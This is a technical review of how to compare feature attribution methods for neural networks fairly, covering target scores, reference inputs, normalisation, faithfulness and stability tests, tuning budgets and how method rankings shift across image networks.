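# Comparing feature attribution methods fairly: test conditions, normalisation and measures of change

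## What do attribution methods produce, and why are they hard to compare?

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine learning model, most often a neural network, by giving each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to that output. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the entries in a loan application. The scores form an attribution map when arranged in the shape of the input, and software usually draws this map as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a colour scheme in which red marks features that raised the output and blue marks features that lowered it.

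Developers read such maps to find out whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Attribution scores could also help lenders meet a legal duty. United States law requires lenders to give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a bank's proposal to use attribution scores to pick those reasons. The choice of method matters because methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation.

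Each explanation concerns one number, the target score. For a classifier this may be the logit, which is the raw score that the network computes for a class, or the probability, which a function called softmax computes from the logits of all the classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits because a class's probability can rise simply when the scores of other classes fall. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, give an example in which two inputs of 100 are added and a sigmoid function converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Each input gets a score of 0.25 when the target is the sigmoid output, and 100 when it is the sum. When one input is switched off, the other's score for the sigmoid output doubles to 0.5, although its value is still 100.

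### How the main methods work

The simplest method computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the target score responds to a very small change in each feature. One backward pass through the network yields all the rates. They can be positive or negative, but Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept only the largest of each pixel's three colour-channel values, which leaves one non-negative number per pixel.

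Gradient times input multiplies the gradient of the target score with respect to each feature by that feature's value. The product is a first-order estimate of how much the target score would drop if the feature were set to zero, so it has the same unit as the target score.

Both methods can miss a feature where the network's response is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, yet the output would drop from 1 to 0 if x went back to 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The reference input stands for "feature absent"; for images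 it is often a black picture. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Each map takes between 20 and 300 gradient calls to compute.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a different method for convolutional networks, image models whose layers hold stacks of small grids called feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over each feature map in the last convolutional layer to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero, so evidence against the class disappears. The result is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the VGG network, and software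 enlarges it to the size of the image.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the input, each with some components missing. The components are words in a text and super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. LIME greys out the missing super-pixels. It records the class probability for every copy and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

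SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average output, reveal the features one at a time and record the change in expected output at each step. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so a feature's SHAP score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output. Calculating them exactly requires every subset of the features, so practical versions estimate them.

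Attention rollout applies to transformers, the architecture of current language models and many image models. Each layer of a transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each position draws on every other. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average these weights over the layer's parallel attention heads, then average the result with the identity matrix to account for the connection that carries each position's own content forward. They then multiply the matrices of successive layers. The calculation does not use the target score, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout, unlike Grad-CAM, does not distinguish between classes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) adds that the method describes propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the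 network's hidden states. How well rollout tracks importance varies. On a task of predicting singular or plural verbs, Abnar and Zuidema found a rank correlation of 0.71 between last-layer rollout and the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment model, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13.

| Method | Unit of a score | Sign | Resolution |
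|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Target score per unit of the feature | Signed, unless the user takes absolute values | One score per input value |
| Gradient times input | Target score | Signed | One score per input value |
| Integrated Gradients | Target score; total is F(x) − F(x′) | Signed | One score per input value |
| Grad-CAM | Target score, with no fixed total | Zero or positive | One score per cell of a coarse grid |
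| LIME | Class probability | Signed | One score per word or super-pixel |
| SHAP | Model output; total is f(x) minus the average output | Signed | One score per feature or group of features |
| Attention rollout | Share of attention; total is one | Zero or positive | One score per word piece or image patch |

### Local and reference-based methods

Even two signed maps of the same resolution can rank different features first without either being wrong. For the model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input x = (1, 10), with the reference input (0, 0), the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (3, 10). The gradient correctly ranks x₁ first if the aim is to raise the output with a small adjustment, because adding 0.1 to x₁ gains 0.3, while adding 0.1 to x₂ gains only 0.1. If the aim is to explain where the output of 13 came from, gradient times input correctly ranks x₂ first, since x₂ contributed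 10 and x₁ contributed 3.

The gradient is a local method, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in a feature. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are reference-based methods, which measure a feature's contribution relative to a reference input. LIME is close to these, since its greyed-out patches serve as the reference. Rollout is neither local nor reference-based. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between local and reference-based scores with two investments, one returning $1.05 per dollar and the other $10. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the next dollar should go into the second, although the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000.

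The literature uses "global" and "local" inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call the second kind "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does the reverse, using "global" for a linear model's coefficient and "local" for the coefficient times the input, while Lundberg and Lee use "local" for any method that explains a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) goes further and judges plain gradients unsuitable for explaining a feature's effect on an individual prediction. That is right about contributions, but it does not apply to someone who wants to know which feature to adjust.

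Reference-based methods also disagree among themselves. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. If the dataset mean in the example above is (0, 0), SHAP gives (3, 10). If the mean is (0, 9), it gives (3, 1), and the first feature again ranks highest, although the model and input are the same. Methods can differ even when they share a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with the reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point of the path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like these that no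 attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Why there is usually no right answer to check against

Such disputes can rarely be settled by comparing each map with a correct one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the evaluation metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups, explains that a correct map would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what people want the map to provide. Even when the model is fully known, as in the linear example, it can have two correct maps.

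Human judgement is a poor test of whether an attribution is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated texts on Christianity from texts on atheism with 94% accuracy, and the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The list looked odd because the model had learned an odd pattern. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who didn't know this might well have blamed LIME. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may reflect the network more closely. Hand-drawn boxes around the object in a picture have a similar flaw, since the background can also contribute to a prediction.

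### Two kinds of change

Researchers fall back on something they can observe, namely what changes when they alter the input or the model.

One approach aims to measure faithfulness, which is how well an attribution map reflects what the model uses, by tracking changes in the model's output. A perturbation test alters or removes features in the order the map ranks them and records the target score. A steep fall after the top features are removed counts in the map's favour. In the linear example, setting x₂ to zero cuts the output from 13 to 3, while setting x₁ to zero cuts it only to 10, so a removal test favours gradient times input. A test that changed each feature by 0.1 would favour the gradient. Choosing a test therefore involves deciding whether the map should show the effect of removing a feature or of changing it slightly.

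The details of a pixel-removal test also affect its results. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from a handwritten digit one by one to compare Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by the effect of removing it alone. Removing occlusion's top pixels changed the target score faster at first, but after about 20 removals Integrated Gradients had the stronger effect. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that results also depend on the size of the altered patches, the values that replace them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that the score may fall only because an image with missing pixels looks like nothing in the training data.

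Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A simple example shows how this happens with two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.1 probability of being positive, adds 0.5 if it contains "superb" or "excellent" (or both), and adds 0.3 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.9. One attribution map ranks "superb" first and another ranks "funny" first. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only the top-ranked word, and a smaller drop in probability is better. Keeping only "superb" lowers the probability by 0.3 and keeping only "funny" lowers it by 0.5, so the first map scores better. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester deletes the top-ranked word, and a larger drop is better. Deleting "superb" doesn't change the probability, because "excellent"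 remains, but deleting "funny" lowers it by 0.3, so the second map scores better.

The other approach measures stability, which is how little an attribution map changes when the input, the model or the random seed changes. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) say in *Robust Explainability* that a map should stay nearly the same when a small alteration to the input doesn't change the model's decision, and should change markedly when an imperceptible one does.

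However, a stable map can be wrong. A method that gave every feature the same score, whatever the model, would be perfectly stable but useless. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) rules out such constant maps with a separate faithfulness condition. It also proves that where tiny changes in the input cause large changes in the output, a map that accurately reflects the model must be unstable too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two features that carry the same information, where each trained model is equally likely to rely more on the first or the second. A ranking of these features that stays the same across models can match a given model's order at most half the time.

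### Three choices that can decide a comparison

The result of a comparison can depend on the test conditions: the models, the inputs, the target score, the reference input and how features are removed. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for instance, runs 13 methods on 8 image networks with the same 1,000 images, always explains the predicted class, and normalises all the maps in the same way.

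Map normalisation means rescaling or shifting an attribution map, or removing its signs, before scoring it. Some normalisation is hard to avoid when one method returns signed logits and another returns shares that sum to one, but the choice of normalisation matters because it can erase information. For example, removing the signs turns the scores (−5, 5) into (5, 5), so a feature that counted against the class looks the same as one that counted for it.

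The remaining choice is how to measure change. Magnitude change is the size of the difference between two maps, and directional change is the change in the proportions and signs of their scores. Suppose one change doubles the map (3, 10) to (6, 20) and another swaps its scores to give (10, 3). The straight-line distance from the original map is about 10.4 for the doubling and 9.9 for the swap. The doubling is larger in magnitude, but only the swap changes which feature ranks first.

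## What must be held constant for a comparison to be fair?

A comparison of attribution methods is fair when a difference in their scores can only come from the methods. Nine other things can produce a difference: the model's weights, the layer each method explains, the target score, the reference input, the images and their preprocessing, the resolution of the maps, the search for good hyperparameters (settings the user chooses), the computing budget and the random seeds. A mismatch in any of them can make the weaker method appear better.

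### The model and the target score

Even a small difference between two models can change the scores of attribution methods. *How to Probe* (2025) compares image models that differ only in whether their final classification layer was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss function, or binary cross-entropy. Attribution maps for the two versions got very different quality scores, and those for the binary cross-entropy version were consistently better. If someone tests a new method on that version and copies an older method's score from a study of the usual version, the new method's score will include an advantage that comes from the loss function.

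For some methods, two models must match in how their layers are arranged as well as in their outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target score and passes it back through the network, with a rule at each layer for dividing a unit's share among the units that feed it. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues merged batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, into the layers next to them. The merged network computes exactly the same function, but on the image classifier EfficientNet-B0 the merge changed the ranking of methods. Before the merge, the α2β1 version of LRP had the best faithfulness score, with 0.29 against 0.28 for another version of LRP and 0.24 for a related method, Excitation Backprop. After the merge it came last, with 0.20 against 0.30 and 0.27. Methods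 that use only the gradient of the whole network don't have this problem.

The target score must also be held constant. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranks the tokens (words or word pieces) of a prompt by their importance for one generated token, and changes only the target score, using the token's logit, probability or log-probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 between the logit and log-probability rankings, 0.62 between the logit and probability rankings, and 0.47 between the log-probability and probability rankings. The top-5 overlap ranged from 0.43 to 0.60.

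The last of these correlations is surprising, because the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. At any single input, p is positive, so both gradients rank the features in the same order. The rankings can differ once a method combines gradients from several inputs, as Integrated Gradients does, because p differs between those inputs. Two researchers who apply the same method to different target scores can therefore get quite different maps, and a disagreement between two methods means little unless both use the same target score.

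Even if every method explains the same target score, that score can be a poor choice. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, for example, logits of −100 and −103 give the first class a probability of 95%, and so do logits of 0 and −3. LRP's scores add up to the target score, so LRP would have to divide −100 among the features in one case and 0 in the other. The logits of GPT-2, an early language model, do lie around −100. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) therefore subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from the target logit, or uses the difference between two logits, and gives every method the same number to explain. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a similar flaw in class activation maps such as Grad-CAM. Adding a constant to a feature map's weights for all classes doesn't change the probabilities, but it makes that feature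 map more prominent in the heatmap.

Changing the target score does not always change the ranking of the methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients that normally explains the probability. Switching it to the logit lowered its evaluation score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.13 on average, but the ranking stayed the same. A drop of that size could change the ranking if the methods' scores were closer together.

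### The reference input and the images

A comparison can involve two reference inputs, because the method may use one to compute the map while the tester uses another to replace the removed pixels. A method has an advantage if the two match. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. These scores don't hurt the method in a deletion test that paints pixels black, since painting a black pixel black changes nothing. If the tester paints the removed pixels white instead, the black pixels may affect the model's output despite their zero scores.

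*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings from deletion and insertion tests are highly sensitive to the choice of reference image. An insertion test reverses a deletion test. The tester starts from the reference image and restores pixels in the order given by the map, so a higher score is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over a black, a mean-coloured and a blurred reference image, and also lists the three results separately. The separate results are useful because an average can hide the fact that a method wins with one reference image and loses with the others.

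Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, measured how much the reference can change a score. They used the same reference to make the maps and to test them, on 500 images and the VGG16 network. Their method, FEI, scored 0.487 on insertion with a uniform reference and 0.628 with a blurred one. The 0.14 difference is more than twice the spread of the eight best existing methods in their main comparison on the same network, which scored between 0.431 and 0.487. In Sarpong and Commey's view, changing the reference changes the question being asked, so such dependence is a failure only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present one result as the canonical answer.

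The methods must also be tested on the same images, because a difference in images can change which method scores higher. Zhang and McMillan ran an insertion test on two sets of bird photographs. On the main set of 3,000, Lift-CAM scored 0.724 and Grad-CAM++, which like Lift-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.718. On a set of 500, Lift-CAM scored 0.739 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.726. Lift-CAM scored higher on both sets, but its score on the larger set is lower than the score of Grad-CAM++ on the smaller one. Differences in preprocessing, or in the number of steps at which the tester records the output, can also change the ranking.

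### Resolution, computing budget and random seeds

A coarse map can beat a fine one simply because averaging scores cancels noise. Suppose a test measures the share of a map's positive attribution that falls on the object. A fine map has scores of 5 and −4 on the object, and 4 and −5 on the background. Its positive scores add up to 9, of which 5 is on the object, so it gets 56%. Replacing each pair with its average gives a coarse map with 0.5 on the object and −0.5 on the background. This map gets 100%, although it contains less information than the fine one.

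The computing budget matters for any method that samples or optimises. FEI, for example, searches for a map in small steps. On VGG16 its insertion score was 0.491 with 50 steps per stage, 0.512 with the usual 100 and 0.518 with 300. The best existing method in the comparison scored 0.487, so using 50 steps would have cut FEI's lead from 0.025 to 0.004. Stopping a competing method early to save time also lowers its score, for reasons unrelated to the method's quality.

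*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists sampling and random optimisation among the reasons one method can give different maps for the same prediction. FEI draws random background colours while it searches. Zhang and McMillan ran it three times on each of 100 images and compared the highest-scored fifth of the pixels. On average, two runs shared 91% of the pixels that either had selected, and 84% for a looser variant of the method. A single run can therefore give an unusually good result by chance, so a researcher who reports the best of several runs for one method should do so for all of them.

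### The explained layer

Grad-CAM, applied at the last convolutional layer, explains only how the end of the network uses the features found by earlier layers. Integrated Gradients, applied to the pixels, has to explain the whole network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) pointed out that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier. They tested eleven methods on the image networks VGG11 and ResNet18. Their extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added LRP and covered seven convolutional networks.

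To compare the methods under the same conditions, Rao and colleagues split each network into two parts, f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x)). They treated f_pre as fixed preprocessing and attributed the output of f_explain to the output of f_pre. Integrated Gradients is usually applied to the whole network, with f_pre doing nothing, while Grad-CAM is usually applied with all the convolutional layers in f_pre. Moving the boundary between the two parts allows each method to be applied at any depth. They compared the methods at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and enlarged all the maps to the image size of 448 × 448 pixels.

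They scored the maps with an existing test, the grid pointing game. The tester arranges four images from different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and explains the logit of one class. The score is the share of positive attribution that lands in the right cell:

L = (positive attribution in the cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid).

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and computed 2,000 maps per method for each test.

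At the layers where people normally use them, Grad-CAM localised far better than the gradient methods. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, applied to the pixels, placed positive scores outside the right cell nearly as often as inside it, but at the last convolutional layer both did about as well as Grad-CAM. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the input of VGG19, its median score was below that of a uniform map. In all seven networks, these methods localised best close to the last layer. Most of Grad-CAM's apparent lead therefore came from the layer at which it was applied. The layer did not explain every difference between methods, though. RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the output, did poorly at every layer, while LRP in its main configuration did well at every layer.

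Even when methods are compared at equal depth, the grid pointing game can penalise correct attributions, because all four images can influence the logit. If the grid contains two similar breeds of dog, the network may use features of the second dog as evidence for the first. Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a setting called DiFull, in which the network processes each image separately and each image has its own classifier with no connection to the other three. Any attribution outside the right cell is then certainly wrong. They also put images of the same class in two opposite corners, to detect methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

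The gradient methods were almost perfect in this setting, but this is weak evidence in their favour because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. Grad-CAM did worse than in the grid pointing game because it highlighted both images of the repeated class. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so a feature map that responds to both images lights up both, although only one of them can affect the output. DiFull also doesn't test whether the scores within the right cell are correct, so a method that scattered its scores at random within that cell would pass. Rao and colleagues therefore treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

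Their last experiment concerned noise. They blurred the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with a Gaussian kernel between 9 and 257 pixels wide. With the widest kernel, Integrated Gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer on VGG11 and VGG19, although it still explained the whole network. The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the blurred maps' localisation scores and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer.

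| Map at the input | No blur | 33 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Blurring raised the correlation for Integrated Gradients on VGG11 from 0.34 to 0.80, but did little for gradient times input on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which the ResNets have and the plain VGG networks lack. Batch normalisation centres the values around zero, which in effect scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they repeated the experiment on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring again did not systematically improve the results.

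The higher scores after blurring are not evidence that the attributions became more faithful. The widest kernel is larger than a grid cell, which is 224 pixels wide, and the test does not penalise the loss of detail because it measures only how much attribution falls in the correct quarter of the picture. Blurring slightly lowered the DiFull scores because some attribution leaked across the cell borders. The experiment does show that the noisy pixel maps contained much of the coarse information that people use Grad-CAM to get.

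### How recent studies match their conditions

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applies attribution to features inside a language model. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Xie and Al-Moubayed took 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small and trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One arm of the study used a linear probe and the other used a small neural network.

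Within an arm, every method explains the same scalar, which is the log-odds for the linear probe and the logit for the neural probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that the scales of the two arms are not comparable. They also drew the test sentences and the 100 reference sentences in a fixed random order, so a larger test contains all the sentences of a smaller one. With this matching, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input should give identical results for the linear probe, and any difference would indicate an error in the set-up. For the neural probe, their rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. These differences are much easier to trace to the methods because the target score and the data were matched.

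The test also has to match the attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed attributions at the last token of a sentence, then checked them by strengthening one feature at a time and measuring the change in the gap between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". The sizes of the attributions agreed better with the measured effects when they strengthened the feature only at the last token than when they strengthened it at every token. In the neural arm, the correlations for SHAP and Integrated Gradients reached statistical significance only with the narrower test, at about 0.28. Even then, the methods explain the probe while the test measures GPT-2 itself, so a low correlation could mean either that the attributions are wrong or that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

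Zhang and McMillan built a common evaluator to compare attribution methods for images. They recomputed every map and score with the same images, resolution, reference and removal steps, and always explained the class that the network ranked first for the original image. They copied no scores from earlier papers, because differences in any of these conditions change the values of insertion and deletion tests. To use the same target class for every method, they had to adapt FG-VCE, which uses comparison images to explain why a network confused two similar classes. They evaluated its output as an ordinary map for a single class.

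Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report:

1. the model, its training data and the target score;
2. what counts as a feature, and how the researchers processed the scores before displaying them;
3. the reference input, or the distribution from which it comes;
4. how the method represents an absent feature;
5. the path or the sampling scheme;
6. which mathematical guarantees the method satisfies and which it doesn't;
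7. the size of the approximation error, the number of samples or steps, and the random seeds;
8. whether the map changes when the researchers randomise the model's weights or the training labels;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known weaknesses that apply to the case.

Two examples show that such a report can be short. In one, the user explains a ResNet-50's logit for the predicted class with Integrated Gradients, using a strongly blurred copy of the image as the reference and 200 steps along the path. The user also states that the result differs by less than 1% from a run with 2,000 steps.

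Sarpong and Commey add a procedure for when two methods disagree. The researcher first confirms that both explain the same target score with the same features, then compares their reference inputs and how they represent absence, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. The checklist is a proposal, not yet an accepted standard, and it omits two conditions relevant to comparisons, namely which layer a method explains and how much effort went into tuning the method.

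### Equal settings or equal tuning?

Identical settings can also be unfair. Testing Grad-CAM at the input, for instance, evaluates it where hardly anyone would use it. Many settings also have no counterpart in other methods, so they can't be equalised. Occlusion needs a patch size, while Integrated Gradients needs a reference input. *o-MEGA* (2025), a system that selects explanations for a model matching posts with claims, therefore searches over methods and their individual settings together. Even Rao and colleagues changed occlusion's settings between layers, using patches of 16 × 16 pixels on the image and 5 × 5 cells on the smaller grids of the later layers.

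A method's hyperparameters can change its score by more than the gap between methods. FEI has a setting that controls how strictly it limits the visible area of the image. At the default value of 0.1, its insertion score on VGG16 is 0.512, ahead of all eleven existing methods in the comparison. The score is similar at 1 (0.513) and 0.01 (0.500), but at 0.001 it falls to 0.339, which is level with SmoothGrad and ahead of only two methods. A competitor who tested only that value would have reported that FEI was one of the weakest methods.

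LRP is more sensitive to its settings. Its γ setting determines how much extra weight positive contributions get, from none at zero to so much at very large values that negative contributions disappear. Rao and colleagues found that LRP localised poorly with γ up to 0.01, especially at the input, and well at higher values, including the commonly used 0.25. Pahde and colleagues tried six values of γ in each of four groups of layers of a VGG-13, with and without merged batch normalisation, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. Stability depended mainly on γ in the first three layers, while how much a map changed when explaining a different class depended mostly on γ in the final classifier. Each measure favoured a different configuration, so there was no single best version of LRP to use in a comparison.

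These results support giving each method the same tuning budget. If one method gets 50 trials and another gets one, the first has an advantage from chance alone. If its configurations are equally good and their scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 50 scores will be about 0.045 above the average. That difference would have been enough to overturn most of the rankings described above.

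An equal budget can mean equal numbers of trials or equal computing time. On the graphics card that Zhang and McMillan used, FEI takes 1.58 seconds per map, RISE 6.34 seconds and Extremal Perturbation, another method that optimises masks, 33.50 seconds. For the same number of trials, Extremal Perturbation therefore needs about 21 times as much computing time as FEI. In an hour, FEI can produce about 2,280 maps and Extremal Perturbation 107. Methods also differ in how many settings they have. A budget of 100 trials would cover a single γ thoroughly, but less than a tenth of the 1,296 combinations of γ that Pahde and colleagues tried for each version of their network.

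The more serious objection is that tuning can exploit the flaws of a test. Zhang and McMillan tested a version of FEI that optimises each map directly for the insertion score, without the constraint that normally keeps the network's internal activations close to those for the original image. It scored 0.729 on VGG16, compared with 0.487 for the best existing method. They then switched off the internal channels on which the original prediction depended. The unconstrained version kept 79% of its score, while the other methods kept between 36% and 42%. Its maps produced the right answer through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. Starting from an entirely black image, it could make the network predict a requested class in 94.7% of trials. Every method went through the same evaluator, so equal conditions did not prevent the misleading result.

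Rao and colleagues found a milder problem with LRP when they inserted an extra layer into a network without changing the function it computes. The version of LRP that had localised best, which a search for the highest localisation score would have selected, then moved nearly all its attribution to parts of the image with no connection to the output.

The model, the target score, the images and the replacement for removed pixels define the question, so they should be identical for all methods. Patch sizes, γ and the number of masks belong to the individual methods, and each method should get the same opportunity to tune them, on images that the final test doesn't use. A comparison should report the results with default settings next to the tuned ones, together with at least one measure not used for tuning, such as the check with switched-off channels. The layer belongs to both groups, because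 it changes the question and is also part of how people use a method. Rao and colleagues dealt with this by reporting each method at several depths. Readers can then compare the results at the last layer if they only need to know roughly where the evidence lies, or at the input if they need an explanation of the whole network.

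## Do method rankings hold across models, datasets and metrics?

Rankings of attribution methods carry over only weakly from one network to another. The best evidence comes from the August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which tests eight image networks under matched conditions. They include ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a plain transformer in which every image patch can use information from every other patch. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S limit this exchange in different ways, and MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolutions. Two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which replaces the usual softmax with a formula that needs less computation.

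The benchmark compares 13 methods on five qualities: faithfulness, localisation (whether the attribution falls on the object), stability, sparseness (how concentrated the scores are) and computing time. Attention rollout and a transformer version of LRP work only on ViT-B/16, so only the other 11 methods have results for all eight networks.

### Reversals between networks

The main localisation test is the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit when its highest-scored pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. A randomly chosen pixel lies inside the box in 61% of the images. The "outline" columns in the table give a stricter measure, the share of all attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. This share is 18% for a random map.

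| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM++, box | SmoothGrad, box | LIME, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
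| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM ties for first place on ResNet-50 but comes last on EfficientViT-B2, where it does worse than a random pixel. Grad-CAM++ is nearly perfect on ResNet-50, below chance on ViT-B/16 and perfect on Swin-B. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, does not drop this far on any network. The rank correlation between method rankings on two networks averages 0.35 across all pairs (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and is only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

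Linear attention probably explains why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. This type of attention spreads information over the whole image, so the network's last feature maps are flatter. In a check on 20 images, the variation in their values relative to the mean was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. Grad-CAM still produces a sharp peak from these flat maps, but often in the wrong place. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences may come from size rather than architecture.

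Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT by both localisation measures, but how well it does on the other networks depends on the measure. The box covers 59% of the image on average, so a perfect box score only means that the peak always lay in a large, usually central rectangle. On the three networks where Grad-CAM has a perfect box score, only 51% to 60% of its attribution lies inside the outline. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, scores higher than Grad-CAM on the outline measure on three networks and ties with it on two, though neither measure tests faithfulness.

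A method can also do well on one quality and poorly on another. Attention rollout is the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps hit the box in only 64% of the images, barely more than chance. Occlusion takes 11 seconds per image, about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad, and does not localise better overall. LIME has the sparsest maps on average, but this partly reflects its large super-pixels.

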